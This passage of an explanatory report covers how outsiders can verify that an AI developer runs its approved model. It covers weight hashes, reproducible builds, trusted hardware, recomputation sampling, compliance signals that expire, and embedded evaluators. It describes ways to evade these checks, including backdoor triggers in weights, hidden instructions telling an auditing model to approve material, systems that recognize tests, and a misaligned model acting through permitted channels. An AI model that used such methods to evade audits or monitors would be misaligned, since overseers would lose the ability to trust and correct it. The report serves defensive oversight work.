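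- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that for a large class of deep networks, the backdoored and honest versions can be statistically almost indistinguishable even to someone who has all the weights.

These proofs cover particular kinds of network and training and don't show that anyone has hidden an undetectable backdoor in a large language model. Examining the training data may not reveal a backdoor either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once clean data is added, so an auditor who examines each dataset separately could miss the backdoor.

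*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging. It proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, an auditor can reconstruct the rule that sets it off, given the weights and as many labeled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. But the auditor has to find those examples first. The proof also excludes attackers who directly set the weights or the randomness of training, and a developer can do both.

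Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for backdoor triggers without running the model. One of his test models answered geography questions correctly until a prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", and then agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar compared the model's weights with those of the original model and several harmless fine-tuned versions, and the word "ledger" ranked first. Across two small models, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knew about the method could train a backdoor to evade it without making the backdoor less effective. The method also needs a trusted original to compare against, which an auditor wouldn't have if the suspected developer had trained the model from scratch.

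A registered hash commits the developer to the exact contents of the file, including any backdoor. If an independent party keeps a copy of the registered weights, auditors can search it for backdoors again when better methods exist, and the developer can't claim that the auditors are examining a different model.

### Source code that doesn't match the program

Reviewers read source code, but a computer runs an executable, the file that a compiler produces from the source. The registered hash covers the executable. A developer could therefore publish harmless source code, build the executable from a different version and register that executable's hash.

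Outsiders can check that the on-chain hash came from the published source code if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, tools and instructions always produce the same bytes. They compile the published source themselves, hash the result and compare it with the on-chain value. If the developer used different source code, the hashes won't match.

Getting identical bytes from repeated builds takes work because compilers may write the time or a file's location into their output, and a build that runs several jobs at once may order the results differently. *Kettle* (2026) points out that one component with this problem among a program's dependencies breaks the guarantee for the whole program. As an alternative, it presents attested builds, which provide evidence of how a file was made. A verifier then has to trust that evidence instead of repeating the build.

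*They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software built for trusted execution environments, distinguishes builds with identical bytes from builds that only behave identically. An on-chain hash requires identical bytes, since two programs with the same behavior can have unrelated hashes. Outsiders also need to know what to build. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) adds the requirement that someone with only the published program can find out which source version and tools produced it. A developer can meet this requirement by listing both in the manifest.

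*No Snake Oil* (2026) cites earlier research which found that differences between published Python packages and their source code are common and not necessarily malicious. A dishonest developer could therefore easily pass off a deliberate mismatch as an innocent one, so a regulator would do better to require an exact match before accepting a hash than to investigate mismatches later.

Someone also has to do the rebuilding. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that reproducible builds don't benefit users until independent verifiers check them and other software acts on the results, and that very few such verifiers exist. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes one for F-Droid, a repository of open-source Android apps. The service rebuilds the apps from source, compares them with the distributed copies and publishes the logs. If an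 AI company won't publish its source, an inspector bound to secrecy could do the same work on the company's premises.

No comparable check exists for the weights of a large model. An outsider would have to repeat the training, which could cost as much as the original run, and even then small rounding differences would normally produce a different file.

### A compromised compiler

A rebuild can match perfectly and still contain code that appears nowhere in the source. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how, using a compiler for the C programming language that was itself written in C. He described it in stages:

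1. He changed the compiler so that it recognized the program that checks passwords at login. When compiling that program, it secretly added a second password that he knew.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. He therefore made the compiler recognize its own source as well, and add both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the result and deleted the changes from the source.

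From then on, the clean source produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program, "with no trace in source anywhere". Reproducible builds don't expose this, because everyone who rebuilds the login program with the compromised compiler gets the same compromised file and the same hash.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect the attack with a second compiler. Let A be the suspected compiler and T an unrelated one. A's parent is the compiler that supposedly built A, often an older version of A.

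```
stage 1  =  the parent's source, compiled with T
stage 2  =  A's source, compiled with stage 1
compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit
```

T is a different compiler, so the stage 1 file won't look like the original parent. But both come from the same source, so they should translate programs in the same way. When stage 1 compiles A's source, the output (stage 2) should be identical to A. If the original parent had added hidden code to A, stage 2 would lack that code and differ from A.

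Wheeler proved that a match means the source and the executable correspond, under these conditions:

- The person doing the test has good reason to believe that T, the computers and the comparison tool contain nothing that would affect the result.
- T handles the programming language in the way the parent's source requires.
- The parent compiler always gives the same output for the same input.
- The tester has the real source code of both A and its parent.

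The second compiler, T, can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. To evade the test, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in a coordinated way. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used. He recommends first checking that the claimed parent of A, the compiler being tested, reproduces A. He found that this check often fails because organizations haven't recorded everything the build needs. Finding a second compiler can also be difficult, probably more so for the specialized compilers that prepare code for AI chips.

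A match doesn't show that the source is harmless. Volkswagen's engine software could have passed both the rebuild and Wheeler's test, although publishing its source would have given reviewers a chance to find the code that detected emissions tests.

### Controlling the update key

A developer with sole control over updates can register an acceptable version for the first inspection and replace it the next day. Both versions will pass the check. An on-chain registry makes the change visible, but people may still misunderstand what the change does.

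Volkswagen's 2014 software update is a good example. Parts of some cars had begun to fail in 2012, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. To detect tests more precisely, they had the software check the steering wheel's angle, since nobody turns the wheel during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the change in new cars and in existing ones during maintenance, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars. If the regulators had been approving hashes, they would have seen a new hash with a reassuring explanation.

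The first countermeasure is to give outsiders enough keys that the developer can't approve an update alone. If an update needs three of five signatures, the developer can hold at most two keys, so at least one outsider has to agree. The same rule has to apply to the key that can replace the registry contract.

The second is to give the signers what they need to rebuild the old and new versions, compare their source code and repeat the tests before the waiting period ends. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the organization that publishes the TPM standard, notes that a transparency log prevents an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. It adds that an unexplained hash doesn't help if a government forces a cloud company to deploy a compromised build.

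A developer could still persuade a signer to cooperate, or get a harmful change past signers who are too busy to examine it. Urgent security fixes will be the most tempting opportunity, because signers have good reason to hurry.

### Changing parts outside the hash

If the manifest leaves out the system prompt, tools, filters or routing, changing one of them is probably the easiest way to alter a system that has passed the check, since it may take only a line of text.

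Such changes are also ordinary business practice. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of companies that sell access to AI models, found that honest providers choose their own default prompts and sampling settings, usually without documenting them. It classified 36 services that offered two open models, and ten of them used heavily compressed weights, stated that they added their own system prompt, or ignored the user's setting for randomness. A verifier who sees unusual answers therefore can't easily tell a forbidden change from a permitted one.

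Listing these parts in the manifest helps only if the measured program rejects anything that isn't listed. Reviewers also have to examine every way the approved program can receive instructions after it starts. For example, a program that downloads its system prompt from the company's website every morning will still match its hash even if the company changes the prompt.

A developer could also steer the system through inputs that can't have a fixed hash, such as an agent's memory or results from a search tool on another company's servers. The program can limit the damage by treating these inputs as information rather than instructions, but the prompt-injection results in Nguyen and Husain's experiment showed that current models don't make that distinction reliably.

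### Undeclared copies

The evidence so far covers only machines that somebody checks. A developer could run the approved system in one building, with measurements that all match, and an unregistered model in another. Checking the first system more carefully would not reveal the second.

Customers can protect themselves by checking an attestation quote on their own connection. This doesn't help with a model the developer uses only internally, for example to write software or do research, because nobody on the other end of the connection wants to check the quote.

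A regulator would need a list of all the hardware that could run an undeclared model, not just the hardware that has submitted measurements. If a company has declared 10,000 AI chips and its purchase records show 12,000, it has to account for the other 2,000. Inspectors could check whether electricity use matches the declared machines and make unannounced visits. The regulator also has to know what the declared machines do when they aren't serving customers.

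A developer could still run a different system on chips rented through another business, perhaps in another country. Its staff would have to keep this secret, and the chips' owner might have to cooperate. But the developer wouldn't need to attack the hash, the blockchain or the hardware, so the on-chain record would look correct.

### Serving users differently

A developer may also want to treat some users differently without hiding a whole data center. There are several ways to do this, and they need different countermeasures:

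- The developer sends some requests to an unapproved server. Each customer's software can detect this by checking the evidence on its own connection.
- The registry lists two approved versions, and the developer gives the weaker one to certain customers. Old approvals should expire, and each answer should identify the version that produced it.
- The approved program contains a rule that depends on the user's account. Reviewers can find such a rule in the source, because it is part of the measured code.

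Showing different users different reference values is equivocation, which a shared record that everyone verifies prevents.

If the developer provides no hardware evidence, outsiders have to rely on test requests. *API-TAIL* introduces a method of the same name for detecting when a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model. A tester who has the advertised model's weights scores each answer by how improbable it is under that model. The tester then adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as an unusual randomness setting, and counts the answers that are still very improbable.

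The study tested the method in 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type, with the substitute answering 10% of requests. In 13 of them, 200 requests gave at least a 69% chance of catching the provider and cost less than 16 cents in fees. The method looks for individual answers that stand out, so it probably needs far fewer requests than a test based on average differences. Honest services triggered a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. In one of the 16 combinations, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, and the method essentially never detected it, even with 400 requests.

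These figures are for a provider that diverts requests at random. A provider that recognizes the tester's account can send all the tester's requests to the real model, so the tester also needs to send requests through ordinary customer accounts.

### What evasion takes once outsiders have some control

A developer has much less freedom to run different software if a separate cloud company owns the machines, outsiders hold most of the update keys, inspectors rebuild the software from source, and customers check the evidence on every connection. To change what customers receive, the developer would then need help from the outside keyholders or the cloud company, or would have to forge an attestation quote, which usually takes physical access to a machine.

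This arrangement depends on the organizations being independent. Trusted Computing Group notes that customers benefit when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, because collusion is less likely. It adds that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. An AI developer that also owned the data center and designed the processors would again be vouching for itself.

| How the developer passes | Main countermeasures | What evasion then needs |
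|---|---|---|
| Registers software that behaves well only during tests | Source review and tests that look like ordinary use | Secrecy |
| Hides a backdoor in the registered weights | Examination of the weights and training data, repeated as methods improve | Secrecy |
| Publishes source that doesn't match the program | Independent rebuilding and diverse double-compiling | Collusion with the people who rebuild it, or secret control of both compilers |
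| Approves a harmful update | Outside signers, a waiting period and new tests | Collusion with a signer, or secrecy about what the update does |
| Changes prompts, tools or routing | A complete manifest and a program that refuses unlisted parts | Collusion with an outside tool provider, or physical access to forge a quote |
| Runs an undeclared copy | A full inventory of hardware and unannounced inspections | Secrecy, and collusion with the owner if the machines are rented |
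| Serves some users a different system | Evidence on every connection and anonymous test requests | Physical access to forge a quote, or secrecy if the rule is in approved code |

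## How could a tamper-evident compliance signal be built?

Even a developer that can't cheat without outside help still has to convince people, week after week, that the approved system is the one running. A compliance signal is a repeated, checkable statement that a system is still in an approved state. One week's statement might look like this:

```
Claim       release 41 answered at least 99% of customer requests
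            from March 2 to March 8 (95% confidence)
Release     manifest hash 9f2c...     audit report hash 51ab...
Evidence    quotes from all 400 listed servers, each with the auditor's nonce
            300 random requests recomputed, no mismatches
Previous    hash of the statement for February 23 to March 1
Expires     March 17
If missing  the service loses its tools, and the auditor tells the regulator
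Signed      by the auditor
```

The claim is specific enough to be proven false, unlike "our system is safe". An auditor supplies the evidence, so the developer can't simply write it. The nonces show that the quotes are recent. Because each statement contains the hash of the previous one, a reader can see if a week is missing. The consequence of a missing statement has to be known in advance, since a company that misses one will usually have a reassuring explanation.

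### Signalling by silence

Because the signal has an expiry date, a failure to renew it tells readers that something may have changed. Internet companies have tried this idea with warrant canaries. In the United States, a government order for user data can forbid a company to reveal the order. A warrant canary is a regularly published statement that the company has received no such order. If one arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it may have received one.

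Those conclusions can be hard to draw. Reddit's transparency report for 2014 included a canary, but the next one, published in March 2016, omitted it. The chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment either way. Riseup, an email provider popular with activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, which alarmed many users. A few months later it explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants in extortion cases. Riseup had worded its canary so broadly that renewing it would have broken a gag order.

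A missed update can also mean somebody forgot. A company can keep publishing a canary that is no longer true, and it is unsettled whether an American court could order it to. Australia banned canaries in 2015, but only for warrants covering journalists' records. The most serious weakness is that nothing supports the statement except the company's word.

A compliance signal is more reliable if renewing it requires evidence that the company can't produce alone. Suppose a government secretly orders a company to alter its model and say nothing. The company can obey, but its servers will produce different measurements, and an auditor who sees them won't sign. The signal then stops without anyone at the company breaking the order. This fails if the government can also compel the auditor, so an auditor in another country would be a useful second signer.

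### From an audit to an approval that lapses

A signal of this kind could be built from parts that mostly exist already:

1. An auditor evaluates a release and signs a statement containing the hash of its manifest and the hash of the audit report.
2. The auditor publishes the statement in an on-chain registry, with an expiry date.
3. At unpredictable times, the auditor sends each listed server a nonce, and the server's hardware returns a quote.
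4. The auditor picks customer requests at random and recomputes the answers, or asks for cryptographic proofs of them.
5. If the evidence is good, the auditor renews the approval. Otherwise it lapses.

The hash in the first step prevents a provider from swapping models unnoticed. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that an auditor may correctly certify one model while a malicious provider deploys another, and users can't tell. If the audit statement includes the hash, users can compare it with the hash in a server's quote.

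The registry would need only a few functions:

```
approve(hash, report, expiry)   needs two auditors; expiry at most 30 days away
renew(hash, evidence, expiry)   needs one auditor; expiry at most 9 days away
withdraw(hash)                  needs one auditor
is_approved(hash)               true only before the expiry date
```

Approvals end automatically. This avoids the weakness in Flashtestations, where an invalid machine stays on the list until someone reports it. Software that depends on the AI system, such as a bank's payment program, can call the last function before accepting an instruction. The contract verifies only who signed, not whether the auditor did the work. As with any registry, whoever can upgrade the contract can remove these rules.

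The longer an approval lasts, the longer a false one can remain valid. In the example above, someone might alter the system on March 9, just after the week covered by the last statement. The auditor should notice during the following week and refuse to sign, but the old statement remains valid until March 17 unless the auditor withdraws it. Customers could rely on an altered system for about eight days. Daily statements would shorten this period, but one day of problems at the auditor's office could then shut down a compliant service.

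Renewal should also include new tests of behavior, because a system whose files haven't changed can still become unfit for its job if the world around it changes. *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets a regulator re-examine a deployed system and compare its score with its pre-deployment score. The tool chooses test inputs and times at random and disguises the inputs, so that the system can't easily recognize an examination or replay memorized answers. The paper demonstrates the tool on one open-source system.

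*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a standard format for much of this record. It covers, in order, the training data, the weights, any compressed version, the deployment and each answer. Each stage produces a signed statement that includes the hash of the previous stage's statement. The signature on an answer covers hashes of the prompt, the output and the weights, plus a nonce, a timestamp and a sequence number. A customer rejects an answer whose timestamp is more than about five minutes off.

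The provider holds the keys at every level of Sharif's design. Anyone with the key for signing answers could sign any model's output and attach the hash of the approved weights. The deployment record has a place for a hardware quote, which would help if outsiders controlled the hardware. The signatures would still be useful in a dispute, because a provider couldn't deny having sent an answer. The proposal was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard, and it was due to expire on October 2, 2026.

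### Auditing code that stays secret

AI companies are unlikely to publish their weights or all of their source code, but an auditor can still link a public conclusion to a secret file. In the simplest arrangement, the auditor rebuilds the software on the company's premises and signs a report containing its hash. Outsiders see the hash and the conclusion. If the company later runs a different build, its hash won't match the one in the report, even though outsiders have never seen either version.

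A hash hides a large file well but may not hide a short one. Suppose a former employee knows that a secret system prompt is one of 10,000 drafts. The employee can hash all of them in a moment and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by joining a long random number to the prompt before hashing it:

published value = H(random number || system prompt)

The company gives the random number only to the auditor, who can then check the prompt. Anyone else would have to guess both the prompt and the number.

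The auditor may also need to keep its test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The company supplies the model and the auditor supplies the questions, and neither has to trust the other with its material. Users can later verify that they are talking to the model that passed. A prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1. An attacker with physical access to the machine can forge attestation quotes, so the audit should run on one that the company can't open.

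*Auditor in a Box* extends this to judgments that can't be reduced to a fixed set of questions. An open-source language model runs inside the TEE, reads the company's private material and releases only what both sides have agreed to. The box guarantees that the agreed code ran, but it is "agnostic about what gets executed". If the auditing model missed half of all violations, the TEE would still produce a valid attestation quote. The private material might also contain hidden instructions telling the auditing model to approve it.

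*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which trusted hardware can certify that a program turned a certain input into a certain output while keeping the program secret. An outsider still needs a reason to trust the secret program, because it could print "compliant" for every input. The auditor's signature on the program's hash provides that reason, but is only as reliable as the auditor's examination.

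### How many requests to recompute

Quotes give evidence about machines, and a company that has forged them could still serve a different model. Recomputing answers provides a separate check. The arithmetic is the same as for random checks of a disk. If an altered model answers 1% of requests, the chance that 300 checks find at least one altered answer is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the figures for other sample sizes:

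| Requests checked | Chance of catching a 1% alteration | Chance of catching a 0.1% alteration | Altered share ruled out by a clean result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | Above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | Above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% | Above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | Above 0.03% |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the altered share p, where n is the number of checks. The result is roughly 3/n. If the true share were higher than that, fewer than one audit in 20 would find no alterations. The 99% in the sample statement comes from this calculation. Claiming that release 41 answered every request would require proof for every request.

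The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many requests the service handles. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day. zkLLM, an older proof system, took about 803 seconds of GPU time to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, so 100 GPUs could prove around 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If every proof passed, the auditor could rule out that more than 0.028% of runs were altered. FlashProve has since made proofs considerably faster.

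The chance of detection also grows as checks accumulate. If the 1% alteration lasts a week and the auditor makes 300 checks a day, the chance of missing it falls below one in a billion. Rare alterations are much harder to find. If the company alters one request in 100,000, a day's checks have a 0.3% chance of finding one, and a year's checks have about a 67% chance. A company that misled only a few chosen customers would probably go undetected unless those customers checked their own connections.

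All these figures depend on four assumptions:

- The auditor samples from a complete list of requests.
- The company commits to its records before it learns which requests the auditor will check.
- A check always exposes an altered answer.
- The auditor reports the results honestly.

The assumption about the list is the easiest to break, because the company can leave the altered requests off it, and then no number of checks will find them. Customers could detect such omissions if the company put a hash of every request and answer into a daily Merkle tree and gave each customer a signed receipt. The customer's software would then ask for proof that the receipt is in the tree. If the company omits 1,000 requests from different customers, and 1% of customers, chosen independently of the company, run this check, the chance that at least one of them notices is above 99.99%. Receipts don't help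 with requests from the company's own staff.

A less reliable check needs a larger sample. If recomputation exposes an altered answer only 80% of the time and 1% of answers are altered, 300 checks have about a 91% chance of catching at least one. Raising that chance back to 95% takes about 370 checks.

### When an honest system fails the check

Recomputation sometimes produces a mismatch even when nobody has cheated, for example because a memory chip flipped a bit or the company recorded the wrong batch size. Suppose this happens in one check out of 1,000. With 300 checks a day, an honest company would have at least one mismatch on about 26% of days, or 95 days a year. If each mismatch ended the approval, the company would soon persuade everyone to ignore the signal.

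The auditor could instead raise the alarm only after several mismatches, but this makes cheating easier to miss:

| Daily checks | Mismatches needed for an alarm | False alarms at an honest company | Chance of catching a 1% alteration in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | About 95 a year | 96% |
| 300 | 4 | About one in ten years | 42% |
| 1,000 | 6 | About one in five years | 96% |

Running more checks therefore reduces false alarms with little loss in the ability to detect cheating. The table assumes that honest mismatches are independent, but one faulty software update could cause hundreds in a day, so the auditor also has to look at why they happened.

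A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the auditing software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The check deters a company less if it knows that people will excuse a mismatch as a malfunction, but the arrangement will collapse if the auditor treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

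For an AI service, the auditor might first rerun the request on a second machine, then ask for the server's logs, and then visit. The service could lose its riskier permissions during these checks. A missing statement needs similar treatment, since the auditor's own computers may have failed. Requiring signatures from any two of three auditors would keep one auditor from ending the approval through an outage or shutting down a company by refusing to sign.

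### Six ways to verify an agreement

Governments that distrust each other face a harder version of the problem. One government may suspect that another is helping its companies cheat, and neither may trust processors made by the other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six approaches for overseeing work that uses thousands of AI chips for months:

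| Approach | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
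| Analog sensors | Power meters and other sensors estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for it | The method has unsolved technical problems and probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie successfully |
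| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence themselves | Other countries can't easily verify what an agency reports |

Only the approach in the first row relies on evidence that the AI chips produce about themselves. It offers the most detailed view of their activity but has the same root of trust as the quotes described earlier. Taps and sensors shift the trust to simpler devices that inspectors can install on existing hardware. Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one approach could verify compliance alone, and that using several would compensate for the weaknesses of each. But they expect that it will be possible to circumvent the chip, tap and sensor approaches until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs need no new technology and could start much sooner.

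*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a separate report from Oxford, concludes that with serious effort, it could be possible within a few years to verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centers. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware and a jointly verified data center for confidential calculations. Detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face much greater political obstacles.

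### Verification without trusted chips

Cankaya's paper sets out the most detailed public plan for avoiding chips that both sides have to trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival countries could both trust, and failed for all but extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without changing its layout. This sabotage is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

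The plan relies on glass instead. An optical splitter is a piece of fused glass fiber that copies the light in a cable, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The check then works like this:

1. Splitters copy all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI servers, and a simple device hashes it.
2. The device sends only the hashes to the verifier. The company keeps the data and recomputes the hashes, to confirm that the device isn't leaking anything else.
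3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The company has to supply the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data center.
4. At least three separate sets of computers in the room rerun the calculation. The company trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
5. If the computers agree, an agreed result leaves the room, such as confirmation that an approved model produced the answer.

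*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the hashing devices. Like the Merkle tree of customer receipts, the hashes commit the company to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. Unlike the receipts, they also cover requests from the company's own staff, as long as those requests pass through a monitored cable. If the company can't produce data matching a hash, it fails the check outright.

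The computers in the sealed room may need fast processors that nobody fully trusts. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer gives the fast processor the inputs but withholds the answer the company claimed. A sabotaged processor therefore can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation correctly to pass.

The plan doesn't need to make cheating impossible. It assumes that a country wants to avoid getting caught, so it should be deterred when

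chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If cheating would be worth $100 million and getting caught would cost $1 billion, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough to deter it. The calculation is much less reassuring if a country expects cheating to give it a decisive military advantage. Guards, cameras and inspections also remain necessary, because someone could bypass the splitters by running an extra cable out of the building. Nobody has yet built or tested the complete system.

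Cankaya published the plan partly to attract criticism, and readers criticized the version on the discussion site LessWrong, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. One argued that recomputing results exactly would require all software in the data center to behave identically each time, and that this burden would push serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for answering requests but maintained that training is harder, partly because each step depends on all the earlier ones. Cankaya had also suggested starting with deployed models and auditing trained ones afterward.

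The objection about false alarms is stronger. To enforce a rule against certain uses, the verifier would need AI inspectors to judge what each answer was for, and they will sometimes be wrong. A cheating country could keep its violations rare enough to resemble those mistakes, and the verifier might learn to dismiss all the alarms. A list of approved models avoids much of this problem, because checking a model against the list requires no judgment.

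Another reader objected that the plan doesn't help if a country can build data centers the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed but considered this a separate and largely political problem. The plan also treats human organizations as the only adversaries. A misaligned model could do harm through its permitted channels while all the hashes match, and the threat of punishment might not deter it. Cankaya's system could show that the approved model was running, but someone would still have to test whether that model is dangerous.

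### Combining methods that fail differently

More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods in May 2026 at AViD, a workshop on verifying AI development. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running seemed feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Companies have their own reason to want this proof, since it can expose an insider who tampers with a deployed model.

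The methods discussed there had different limits. Hardware attestation is vulnerable to physical attacks, and current versions are usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Power sensors give only a rough picture of what a data center is doing, though this can be an advantage between rivals because it reveals fewer secrets. The workshop's summary concludes that good evidence will probably require combining hardware, systems, cryptography and outside measurement, and that many of the methods aren't ready for large-scale use.

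Combining checks helps only if no single failure defeats all of them. If an auditor relies on attestation quotes from the company's servers and on an audit inside a TEE on those same servers, one stolen signing key could defeat both. Recomputing randomly chosen answers on the auditor's own machines would still work, because the stolen key can't change what the approved weights produce. A chip inventory and a power meter address the separate risk that the company is running something it never declared.

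### Evaluators inside the company

People can notice things that no hash covers, such as a project that colleagues won't discuss. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work.

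*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This right works a little like a warrant canary but is more informative, since readers learn how much the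 missing material matters as well as that it is missing. They still can't check the reasoning themselves.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organizations. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it granted. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. The later publication terms answer part of this criticism, because a report is worth more if Anthropic can't veto it. But they don't give METR the power to stop a release, and the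 access still depends on a company's consent.

Embedded evaluators could strengthen a compliance signal by signing part of it. They could confirm that the manifest covers the filters and routing that engineers actually use, or ask what an unlisted cluster is for. Their statement should expire like the rest of the signal, so that if the company ended their access, the lack of a current signature would be visible within days, whether or not they were free to explain it.

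### What the law requires

No law appears to require an AI company to publish a hash of a deployed model, attest to it or maintain such a signal. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, requiring high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. Sharif maps the proposed chain of signatures to four articles of the Act, but this is Sharif's own reading, and the Act doesn't prescribe the method. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, which supports the human side of verification more than the technical side.

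Other commitments are voluntary. Anthropic notes that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A regulator could go further and require an unexpired signal for a license or a government contract. A lapsed signal would then have a legal consequence. At present, it would have one only if the company had agreed to it in a contract.
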